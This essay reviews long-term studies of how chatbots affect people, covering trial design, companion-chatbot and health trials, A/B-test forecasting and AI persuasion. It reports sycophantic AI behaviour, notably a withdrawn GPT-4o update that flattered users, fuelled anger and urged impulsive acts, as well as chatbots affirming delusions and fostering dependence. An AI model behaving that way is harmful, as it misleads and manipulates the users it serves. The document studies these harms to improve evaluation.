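# Long-term experiments in AI safety evaluation and why few are run

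## What a long-term study of an AI system is

AI safety evaluation is the study of what harm an AI system could do. In most evaluations, an evaluator asks the system a question, or has one conversation with it, and scores its responses. A long-term study follows the system's users for weeks, months or years to see how using it affects them and what they are able to do.

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at Google, gives an example of what a single session can hide. A user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may simply be curious or thinking aloud, but one mention a week for ten weeks may be a sign of something more serious. The amount of text is about the same in both cases, but the time span differs. A test that scores sessions one at a time would find only one mention in each weekly conversation, so if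 it flagged either user, it would probably flag the wrong one. A test that pooled the text and dropped the dates would not distinguish between the two.

Mitchell and colleagues use the term *longitudinal effects* for impacts that become more pronounced, or only appear, as the interaction continues. A short study with enough participants might detect an effect that starts weak and grows, but it cannot detect one that has not appeared yet, however many participants it has.

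Length alone is not the worry, though. Someone who uses a system for a year may learn a great deal from it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, locate the risk in the direction that repeated use takes. They imagine a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading of events and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the assistant may go on confirming the same account until alternatives become hard to consider. Li and colleagues offer this as a scenario to investigate and do not claim that it is common. (The length of task that an AI agent can complete on its own, which also goes by the name of a time horizon, is a different quantity and has no bearing on how long people have used a system.)

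### Exposure time, follow-up and repeated measurement

A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly over time. Its *exposure time* is how long the participants use the AI system under study, or go without it. *Follow-up* is measurement after the exposure ends, to see whether an effect lasts.

A study's calendar length does not show how much of it was exposure and how much was follow-up. Write $e$ for the weeks of exposure and $f$ for the weeks between the end of exposure and the last measurement. A study with $e = 26$ and $f = 0$ and one with $e = 1$ and $f = 25$ could both fairly be called six-month studies. The first can show what half a year of use does, but the second can show only whether a week of use has a lasting effect. Even if that effect has gone by the 26th week, someone who had kept using the system might be doing badly by then.

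Even a long study can miss lasting effects if it measures people only right after each session, because a person could feel better after every conversation and still be lonelier at the end of the year. Li and colleagues point out that measuring beyond the session helps separate momentary relief from more durable outcomes, and they mention research on AI companions in which users felt less lonely just after use over the course of a week.

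A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly. Repeated surveys of different people are easily mistaken for one because they also show change over time. Suppose a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in January finds that 20% are lonely, and a survey of another 1,000 in July finds 30%. The users may have become lonelier, lonelier people may have started using chatbots, or more contented users may have stopped. Only measurements of the same people can distinguish these explanations. An unchanged average can also hide improvement in some users and decline in others. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some, negative for others and small or absent for the rest.

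### Outputs and what follows from them

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) divides the effects of an AI system into *first-order effects*, which are its immediate outputs, *second-order effects*, which are the longer-term results of people using it, and *third-order effects*, which are broader changes in society. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items scored mostly by machine, are well suited to first-order questions such as whether a model's answer is accurate or toxic. They cannot settle a second-order question such as whether AI assistants improve the quality of work, because the answer depends on what people do with the output. Schwartz and colleagues assign such questions to programme evaluation, which observes people in a laboratory or where they actually use the system.

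A long-term study of an AI system measures the system's effects on people over an extended period. An evaluator who ran the same benchmark on a chatbot every day for a year would still learn only about its outputs. A trial that lasts one afternoon can measure a change in people, but only the change that one afternoon produces.

### Harms that may take months to appear

Mitchell and colleagues sort longitudinal effects into four kinds (socio-affective, cognitive, epistemic and clinical) and give reasons why each should take time to develop. These reasons are mostly arguments about mechanism, with a few studies behind each, and are best read as hypotheses to test.

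*Emotional dependence* is reliance on an AI system that interferes with relationships with other people. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the bond strengthens as the system remembers past conversations and becomes more personal, and the harm is a change in the person's social habits. Such habits take time to change, so a study would have to repeat questionnaires on loneliness and attachment, and have participants regularly report how much time they spend with others.

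*Loss of skill* builds up through lack of practice. An evaluator who looks only at assisted work will miss it, because the user's work in any one session may well be better than before. Evaluators can measure the loss by having participants do the task unaided. Researchers have already linked the use of satellite navigation to weaker spatial knowledge. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that some cognitive and psychological harms may emerge only after sustained use or once the tool is gone.

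*Shifts in belief* may consist of many small movements, each too slight to notice. Software that checks for manipulation one session at a time also misses persuasion spread over many sessions. The extreme case is a chatbot that keeps affirming a user's delusion. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which accumulated conversation history was enough to make models give delusional responses. An evaluator can supply such a history in minutes, so this part of the process can be tested without a study lasting months. The model's replies do not show, however, whether a person would come to hold the belief more firmly.

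*Clinical harm* covers new or worsening anxiety, depression and suicidal thinking, as well as escalating compulsive use. It includes the ten weekly mentions of depressive thoughts. Cause and effect are also hardest to separate in this category. Li and colleagues observe that if a user grows more isolated while talking to an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have led the person to use the assistant, or both.

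Mitchell and colleagues' taxonomy omits a further harm, *growing competence in misuse*, probably because the victim is somebody other than the user. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run experiments on what people can do with AI, and seven of the 16 experiments they discussed dealt in some way with worst-case misuse by an attacker. An interviewee from an AI company expected a complete novice to gain little from a model at first, because they wouldn't know how to use it, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. If that is right, a test of novices over a day or two understates the danger. Another interviewee complained that people confuse how well users perform with AI today with how well they would perform some years after a model's launch, when they have had time to get better at using it.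 Safety decisions often depend on this later performance, which a brief trial doesn't measure.

*Affective AI Safety* (2026) argues that single-turn, multi-turn and long-term harms differ in kind, because the timescale determines what counts as a harm and whether the person can perceive it. This seems right for loss of skill, which has no meaning within a single assisted session. It is less clearly right for delusional reinforcement, where a long transcript reproduces at least the system's part in the problem. Making test conversations longer will therefore help with some of these harms but not others.

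Regulators' usual methods are poorly suited to gradual harms. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, drew on a British workshop of 13 researchers, policy practitioners and people from civil society and business. They argue that the risks emerge through sustained engagement, while common risk assessments are static and done before release or on a fixed schedule. They also doubt that ordinary surveys and trials capture relationships that keep changing. This is expert judgement from a small group that disagreed little, and Pi and colleagues note that most participants worked on AI safety or critical theory and few were building AI tools.

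### Randomized trials and what they estimate

To show that an AI system caused a change, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system over the same six months, so researchers use a *comparison group* of participants who go without the system or get a different version. In a *randomized trial*, researchers assign participants to groups at random. According to the glossary in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in outcomes to the intervention rather than to pre-existing differences. Some differences between the groups remain by chance, but they shrink as the groups grow.

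A randomized trial can include comparisons that are not randomized. Li and colleagues report that in a four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues, the randomly assigned conditions made no significant difference to the measured outcomes, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, heavy use may have made them worse off, or those who were already struggling may have used it more.

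A *human uplift study* measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do, usually through a randomized trial. The term is common in AI policy, but Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer because it presupposes an improvement and some of these studies find none. Organisations also use "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, whereas the UK government's AI safety institute associates uplift studies with harmful tasks by bad actors. Under the standards, researchers should therefore state what they are estimating.

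A study's *estimand* is the quantity it is designed to estimate, defined by the system, the people, the comparison, the outcome and the length of time. In a hypothetical study of adults in Britain who have never used a companion chatbot, the estimand could be the average difference in loneliness score after 26 weeks between people randomly assigned to a named version of a chatbot with its memory on and people randomly assigned to the same version with its memory off, counting everyone in the group to which they were assigned. Measuring the difference after four weeks would change the estimand. So would using a comparison group with no chatbot, because the study would then measure the effect of the whole product instead of the effect of memory.

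The final clause of the example matters more the longer a study runs. Counting everyone as assigned gives the *intent-to-treat effect*, which is the effect of being offered the system, whether or not people take up the offer. The effect among those who use the system because they were offered it is the *complier average causal effect*. If $p_1$ is the share of the offered group that uses the system and $p_0$ the share of the comparison group that does, then

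$$\text{complier effect} = \frac{\text{intent-to-treat effect}}{p_1 - p_0},$$

provided that the offer affects the outcome only through use and puts nobody off using the system. Suppose an assistant lowers its users' scores on an unaided test by 5 points, and nobody in the comparison group has it. With 90% of the offered group using it in the first month, the intent-to-treat effect is a loss of 4.5 points. If only 40% use it in the sixth month and the loss among users is still 5 points, the intent-to-treat effect has fallen to 2. A reader might take that for a harm wearing off, when all that has changed is how many people use the assistant.

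Three kinds of validity describe what can go wrong between such a number and the conclusion someone draws from it:

- *Internal validity* is the extent to which the study shows that access to the AI system, and nothing else, caused the difference between the groups.
- *External validity* is the extent to which the effect would hold for other people, settings, tasks and AI systems.
- *Construct validity* is the extent to which the treatment and the measurements match the things they are supposed to stand for, as when a loneliness questionnaire stands for emotional dependence.

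Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described a trade-off between realism and causal inference. Studies that are closer to real, longer-term use give the comparison group more opportunity to get hold of AI, while short, tightly controlled studies allow cleaner causal inference but resemble ordinary life less.

Mitchell and colleagues compare three other ways to gather long-term data. Controlled trials can isolate a cause, but participants drop out, behave differently because they know someone is logging their conversations, and typically take part for only weeks. Field studies, which follow people's ordinary use through diaries or conversation logs, are larger and more realistic, but they don't support causal claims, and AI companies hold most of the data. Simulated users are language models instructed to play a person talking to the system under test. Researchers can use them to run through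 dangerous scenarios without exposing anyone to harm, but the results only show how the system behaves, not what would happen to a person.

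## How long existing studies run

Mitchell and colleagues' observation that people in controlled trials typically take part for only weeks is true of most trials that safety researchers cite, though not of every chatbot trial. Four randomized trials supply much of the experimental evidence on how repeated chatbot use affects people's social lives, and none ran longer than four weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people talk to ChatGPT by text or voice. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how warm and personal a model's replies were. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) compared the companion chatbot Replika with word games. In *Sycophantic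 AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested sycophancy, which in their study meant actively affirming users' views and reasoning.

Longer trials come mostly from health research. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a 12-week trial with university students in psychological distress. The longest trial in the table below lasted a year. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises its results, which appeared in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*.

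| Trial | Exposure time | Participants | Comparison group | Main outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days, at least 10 minutes a day | 183 adults | Word games | Social health and relationships | No significant overall effect |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks, 12 conversations | 1,364 US adults | Impartial chatbot, challenging chatbot or no AI | Where people seek advice; satisfaction with social contact | Against the impartial chatbot: more inclined towards AI advice, less satisfied |
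| Fang and colleagues | 28 days, at least 5 minutes a day | 981 adults | Other versions of the chatbot; nobody without one | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, problematic use | Slightly less loneliness and less socialising overall; heavier users fared worse |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks, 5–10 minutes each weekday | 2,028 UK adults | Colder versions of the same model | Appeal, attachment, psychosocial health | Appeal faded, attachment persisted, no benefit to health |
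| ReachMD | 12 weeks | University students in distress | Face-to-face group therapy | Anxiety | Lower anxiety with the AI platform |
| Yesil | 12 months | 400 new and expectant mothers | A children's book each month | Anxiety and depression | No significant difference |

### What three or four weeks can show

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking to the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). Over the 28 days, participants on average became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. Neither change can be attributed to the chatbot, because every participant used one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both. Running the same design for a year would have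 made this problem worse, because more would have changed in participants' lives.

The comparisons between conditions are hard to interpret because people chose how long to use the chatbot. Among people who spent the same amount of time on it each day, those using either voice ended the trial slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than those using text. But the voices also led people to talk for longer, 5.56 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one, compared with 4.35 by text. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but it doesn't make people who chose to type for six minutes a day similar to those who chose to speak for that long. Holding time constant therefore reintroduces some of the differences that randomization was meant to remove. The link between heavier use and worse outcomes, mentioned earlier, has the same weakness.

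Four weeks was also short given how stable loneliness is. In Fang and colleagues' model, the coefficient of starting loneliness on final loneliness was 0.88, so a one-point gap between two participants at the start would on average still be 0.88 points at the end. The researchers took baseline measurements of emotional dependence and problematic use after participants had used the chatbot for a week. The baseline therefore includes any changes from that first week, and the trial followed these two outcomes for three weeks.

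Unlike Fang and colleagues, Guingrich and Graziano included a group that did not use a chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games on a personal device for at least ten minutes a day, surveyed them on days 1, 7, 14 and 21, and interviewed them on the first and last days. The two groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships, but this is limited evidence of safety because the study could have missed small effects. If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of their averages would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 0.4 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Ibrahim and colleagues later reported an effect of sycophancy on social satisfaction that was half that size.

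Within the chatbot group, Guingrich and Graziano found that people who wanted social connection more at the start tended to see Replika as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported that it had a greater impact on their social interactions and relationships. One of the scales measured the size of the impact, whether helpful or harmful, so a greater impact doesn't necessarily mean a worse one. The pattern also doesn't establish a cause, because the study randomly assigned people to use Replika but not to see it as human-like. People who are more inclined to report strong experiences might score high on both human-likeness and impact.

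The trial lasted three weeks, and the researchers contacted participants again four weeks after it ended to see whether either group had kept up its assigned activity. This follow-up could not show whether three weeks with Replika had delayed effects on loneliness, or whether any effects had faded.

Ibrahim and colleagues studied a much larger sample and asked a more specific question. They assigned US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, an impartial one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, because a chatbot's agreement could do harm there. The results may therefore overstate the effect of sycophancy in a typical conversation.

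Compared with the impartial chatbot, the sycophantic one narrowed the gap between people's inclination to seek advice from AI and from friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Its users also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they did not spend significantly less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so that result needs replication more than their main outcomes do.

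The researchers measured advice-seeking and social satisfaction weekly in the chatbot groups, but participants without AI completed only the first and last surveys. The trial thus shows that an affirming chatbot left people less satisfied than an impartial one did, but not that either left them worse off than having no chatbot. The shift in advice-seeking appeared early and lasted all three weeks. Participants' feeling of being understood by the AI kept growing, even though the chatbot didn't remember earlier conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects would intensify or level off over months or years.

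Kirk and colleagues' trial is the most informative about change over time, because participants rated the model after every conversation. The researchers used a *steering vector*, a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as claiming feelings or showing an interest in the user. While the model ran, they added a multiple $\lambda$ of this vector to its activations. They used five values of $\lambda$ between $-1$ (cold and formal) and $+1$ (intensely personal), which they could treat like doses of a drug. They also randomized whether people discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the model could access earlier conversations.

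In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the advantage had fallen to 4 points, as participants tired somewhat of the warmer versions and came to like the colder ones more. A one-session trial would have measured the 11-point advantage but not its decline.

The main measure of attachment was *separation distress*, or how sad participants felt when the week's conversations ended. Unlike enjoyment, it rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and slightly faster with relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret falling enjoyment together with rising distress as an early sign that people may come to want an AI companion more while liking it less. They classed 23% of participants as following this pattern, and estimated that it would affect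 one additional person for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. However, most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. Part of what looks like growing attachment could be a reaction to the end of the study, and a six-month trial of the same design might show the same jump in its last week. Measuring distress during a planned interruption halfway through would help distinguish these explanations.

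The month of conversations brought no detectable benefit to psychosocial health. For emotional health, the difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval $-0.05$ to $0.05$), which rules out all but a very small average effect over four weeks. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

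Kirk and colleagues also ran a second trial, in which 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. The first trial had four weeks of exposure and hardly any follow-up. After those four weeks, relationship-seeking versions had raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points. In the second trial, the difference after a month was 1.3 points and not statistically significant. The effect may need repetition, but one conversation might also have had an effect that faded before anyone measured it. The researchers also did not assign people at random between the trials, which makes the results harder to compare. Testing the repeated-use group again after a month without the model would have made the comparison fairer.

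In all four trials, participants used the system for only a small part of the study period. Fang and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over 28 days. Kirk and colleagues scheduled 20 weekday conversations, totalling between 100 and 200 minutes, and Guingrich and Graziano's schedule came to at least three and a half hours. Somebody who talks to a chatbot for half an hour a day reaches two and a half hours in five days. Spreading use over weeks is still useful because spacing matters for some harms, but null results from these trials are weak evidence about people who use a companion for hours every day. The researchers also required a minimum amount of use and paid participants for it, so participants had less opportunity to stop when they got bored, or to turn to the chatbot mainly when they were upset.

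### Trials of three months to a year

The year-long trial shows that researchers can run a randomized comparison for much longer. According to Yesil, the investigators enrolled 400 people across 49 US states and the District of Columbia between October 2023 and December 2024. All were pregnant or had a baby under six months old, and all identified as members of a racial or ethnic minority. The investigators randomly assigned them to receive either access to a maternal health chatbot or a monthly children's book.

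After 12 months, the adjusted average anxiety score was 0.10 points higher in the chatbot group than in the book group (95% confidence interval $-0.77$ to $0.96$), on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. The average depression score was 0.23 points lower (interval $-1.05$ to $0.59$), on a scale from 0 to 27. Yesil rightly presents this as a failure to help. Safety evaluators can also use these intervals, which make it unlikely that a year's access raised average anxiety by more than about one point or average depression by more than about 0.6. Some participants could still have got much worse while others improved.

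The repeated measurements also changed one conclusion. When compared only at 12 months, participants who had been pregnant at enrolment reported more pregnancy complications if they had the chatbot, but this association disappeared when the investigators modelled the data over time. Within the chatbot group, heavier users slept longer but were more anxious, and a year of data did not show whether anxious people asked more questions or the answers made them worry. Like Fang and colleagues' result on heavy use, this finding comes from a comparison that was not randomised, and extending the study did not fix that.

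The chatbot was almost certainly Rosie, developed at the University of Maryland. A trial registry record for Rosie, reproduced by Syfrah (2023), matches Yesil's account on the 400 participants, the October 2023 start, the monthly children's book and the measurements at 12 months. The record lists depression, emergency room visits and attendance at the baby's check-ups as the primary outcomes, but not anxiety. It describes Rosie as an educational tool that answers questions about pregnancy and infant health using verified sources such as children's hospitals and government agencies.

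That limits what the trial can show about the harms in the previous section. A tool that answers questions about a baby's sleep gives its users less reason to become attached than a companion chatbot does. The result is also an intent-to-treat effect, so it could be close to zero simply because many mothers stopped using Rosie. The trial shows that it is possible to run a year-long randomized trial of a chatbot, but not that a year with a general-purpose assistant or a companion is harmless.

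The Maryland team worked up to the long trial in stages. *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers* reports a three-month pilot in which 15 mothers used the app and 14 received books. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* reports a separate three-month pilot with 30 participants. It recommends that future trials have longer follow-up and either give both groups equal incentives for engagement or test the chatbot without directly paying anyone to use it. Paying participants to use a chatbot can keep exposure high in a long trial, but they might not use it the same way without the money. Maryland Today, the university's news outlet, reported a $3.7 million grant from the US National Institutes of Health for Rosie's development.

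A shorter trial with new mothers had more encouraging results. *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, 2026) tested an app that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment for changing unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. Shroff (2025) reports in *Mental Health Chatbot Woebot Shown to Help with Postpartum Depression and Anxiety* that users' symptoms improved within two weeks relative to people on a waiting list, and that the improvement was still there at six weeks. The two results together don't show that early benefits disappear within a year, because the studies differed in more than length. Woebot is a treatment, while Rosie is a source of information. The comparison groups also differed, since people on a waiting list know they're waiting for help, whereas Rosie's comparison group received something every month. To find out whether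 a benefit fades, researchers would have to measure the same participants at six weeks and again at 12 months.

The 12-week trial that ReachMD describes compared an AI platform with a demanding alternative, face-to-face group therapy. Students using the platform had lower anxiety scores at the end, a useful result for a university counselling service. The trial does not show how the platform would affect students who were not in distress, or whether its users would find it hard to give up.

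Another apparent 12-week trial, a 2023 study by Skjuve and colleagues on intimacy and self-disclosure with a chatbot, is probably not a trial. Mitchell and colleagues list it as randomized, which seems to be a mistake. Skjuve and colleagues followed 28 new users of Replika through surveys and interviews, without assigning anyone to go without it. Guingrich and Graziano reviewed earlier studies that had assigned people to chat with a chatbot and gave their range as three to five weeks. They cited Skjuve and colleagues separately, as evidence that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular contact to form. The study describes how 28 people's relationships with Replika developed over three months in much more detail than the randomized trials do, but it cannot show what those people's lives would have been like without Replika. If it is excluded, the longest of the companionship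 trials discussed so far lasted five weeks.

Observational studies run longer, and include a 12-month survey panel on loneliness, but their participants chose for themselves whether to use AI.

### Counts of study length

Establishing how rare long studies are would take a systematic search that records their durations, and nobody appears to have published one for AI safety. The nearest equivalent, from mental health, is *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, which combines ten randomized trials with 1,301 participants in six countries. Treatment lasted between one and 16 weeks. Four trials also measured participants after treatment had ended, two after one month and two after three months.

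Eight of the ten chatbots tested in these trials were of an older, retrieval-based kind, which selects replies from a prepared stock. Only two generated new text as ChatGPT does. Both trials with three months of follow-up used retrieval-based chatbots, and the longest follow-up for a generative one was one month. The count therefore overstates the long-term evidence on the type of chatbot that most people now use. The trials also studied people seeking treatment for anxiety or depression, not the general public.

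The best overview of human uplift studies is an interview study by Paskov and colleagues, led by researchers at RAND. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 16 of the 53 experts they had approached, for 30 to 70 minutes each. They found candidates through a quick literature review and interviewees' suggestions. The interviewees were mostly men, based in the United States and working at universities or independent research institutes, and only one worked for an AI company. Two researchers independently coded each transcript for problems and solutions. This method is a reasonable way to learn what goes wrong in such studies but a poor way to estimate how common any kind of study is, particularly inside AI companies.

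Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies, which ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Only three had more than 1,000. All but one were randomized trials that compared people given access to a language model with a control group. Six dealt with biology or biological risk, and others covered software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine and the social sciences. Theirs is the most detailed survey of the field, but its summary of the sample gives no durations, so readers can't tell from it how long a typical uplift study lasts. At least one biology trial, by the research organisation Active Site, kept novices working in a laboratory for several weeks.

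Unpublished studies add to the uncertainty. Of the 16 studies, nine had been published by the time of the interviews and four were under review. The interviewees expected commercial or security concerns to keep the other three from being published. A literature search would have missed those three regardless of their length, and it could miss a company's year-long study of its own users for the same reason.

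## Whether effects in the first weeks predict effects after months

Year-long trials would be unnecessary if researchers could work out an AI system's later effects from its early ones. The argument for relying on short trials has three premises:

1. A trial lasting a few weeks can measure the outcome that matters, or an early sign of it.
2. After those weeks the effect either stays the same or changes in a way that researchers can predict.
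3. Researchers learn how effects change from other products or earlier systems, and what they learn also holds for the system under test.

How exact the prediction has to be depends on the decision. A company choosing between two versions of a chatbot may only need to predict which one will be better for users in a year. An evaluator deciding whether a harm is serious enough to justify a restriction also needs to predict how large the harm will be.

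Internet companies have a great deal of experience predicting long-term effects from short experiments. They run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product, and most of these tests last two weeks or less, although the companies care about results over quarters or years. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a day-long workshop. Their standard example is predicting the number of daily users after six months from a seven-day test of a ranking algorithm. They suggest that changes to a chatbot's model or standing instructions may pose a similar problem. The platforms mostly measure activity and revenue, so their experience shows how effects on behaviour develop but not whether users end up better off.

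### Effects that last, fade, grow or reverse

The workshop participants largely agreed that early and late effects usually have the same sign. In a review of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Researchers at Microsoft found no experiment in which a statistically significant result in one direction later became significant in the other.

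This is good evidence for short trials, but it isn't conclusive for safety. Two decisions can match even if the effect has halved or doubled in between, and two months is still a short time. Companies also tend to stop a test early when the effect is very large, especially if it is obviously bad. The tests that run long enough to produce a late result are therefore mostly those without very large effects. Sigerson and colleagues note that these tests contain less evidence on negative effects than on positive ones, whereas a safety evaluator would want more evidence on the negative ones.

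Their examples also include effects that changed a great deal:

| Platform and change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest: badges | Daily users up 7% | Up 2.5% |
| Pandora: number of adverts | Effect measured at two months | Could be more than twice as large after a year |
| YouTube: lower ranking for "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Higher than in the comparison group after three months |
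| Facebook: only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Facebook: fewer quality filters in the feed | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |

A common reason effects fade is the *novelty effect*, in which people are keen to use a new technology at first and lose interest as they get used to it. The declining appeal of the warmer chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial looks like an example. But familiarity can also make a tool more useful. In *Not Just Novelty*, Long, Gero and Chilton (2024) gave 12 people with scientific or technical expertise a seven-step AI tool for writing the opening of a Twitter thread about their field. Each person used it in ten sessions over three weeks. They took about 4.3 sessions to get familiar with it and then rated it 12.1% more useful than before, mainly because they had learned to edit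 the prompts.

A single session would have understated how useful these people came to find the tool. But the study had no comparison group and the participants rated the tool themselves, so part of the improvement could reflect practice at writing the threads. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, list other things that change with use: people's initial belief in a tool may affect how they judge it, and they may later customise it, find new purposes for it or abandon it. Some of these changes would strengthen an effect and others would weaken it, so the list alone isn't enough to predict whether the effect will grow or shrink.

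Short trials may measure only a small part of an effect that grows over time. Google's researchers found that when they changed the number of adverts, the effect rose steeply and then levelled off along a roughly exponential curve. Workshop participants said that the effect of a ranking change on daily social media use takes around a month to reach half its long-run size. If that effect follows the same kind of curve, a one-week test would capture about 15% of it and a four-week test about 48%. A chatbot harm that grew at this speed could be too small to detect in a four-week trial but large enough to matter after a year.

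Reversals are rarer, and the workshop participants associated them with certain kinds of change, including those to the quality or relevance of content. Microsoft once deliberately made the results of its search engine, Bing, worse. Users put more effort into refining their searches to complete the same task, which could look like greater engagement in a short test, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. The Facebook and YouTube reversals in the table also involved quality. People may click on poor content for a while before they tire of it. Something similar could happen with a chatbot that flatters its users, but none of these experiments tested a chatbot.

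### How long AI persuasion lasts

The best evidence on how AI's own effects change over time comes from persuasion research, because several teams surveyed participants again after a delay. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults spent an average of nine minutes discussing a political issue with a language model that tried to change their minds. One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 5,198 people, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued in favour of immigration. The conversation shifted attitudes by 0.363 scale points immediately and by 0.206 after five weeks, or 57% of the original effect, although about a third of the participants did not complete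 the later survey.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion immediately after participants' conversations and again five to ten months later. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4. The immediate results correctly predicted which would be more persuasive months later, but they overstated the AI's lasting effect by a factor of nearly seven.

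Also measuring the effect after a month might not have made the forecast accurate. If 40% of an effect survived each month, 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.13 after five months, well below the 1.9 points the researchers found. Attitudes seem to fall back quickly at first and more slowly later. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues, but it shows that the forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the decline.

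These experiments exposed people to the persuasive model for a few minutes and then followed them for weeks or months, so they don't show what would happen to someone who kept talking to it. Suppose a person has one conversation a month, each conversation shifts their view by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift remains by the next one. The total shift just after each conversation would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, and would eventually approach 16.7. An effect that fades after one conversation can still build up with repeated use. In practice, later conversations might add less, since a person who already agrees can't shift as far.

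### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A short test can also fail because it measures the wrong outcome. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard evaluations generally looked good before release, and that the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI began a full rollback the next day.

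*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first statement about the update, which said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. The fault was apparent within two days of the full release, so the update doesn't seem to be another case of an early benefit that later turned into harm, although the statement makes it sound like one. OpenAI's longer account says that the A/B tests lacked the right signals and that no pre-release evaluation specifically tracked sycophancy. It doesn't describe any measurements of the same users over months.

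Running the same A/B test for a year might not have helped. OpenAI's measures in such tests included thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of responses and patterns of use, and people might have kept approving of a model that agreed with them. The update had also introduced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, so OpenAI was partly testing the model with the same kind of rating it had used in training. A direct test for sycophancy could have been short, and after the rollback the company said it was adding such tests to its release process.

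The case undermines the first premise, that a short trial will measure what matters, but it is weak evidence about how effects change over months.

### Surrogate outcomes and the surrogate index

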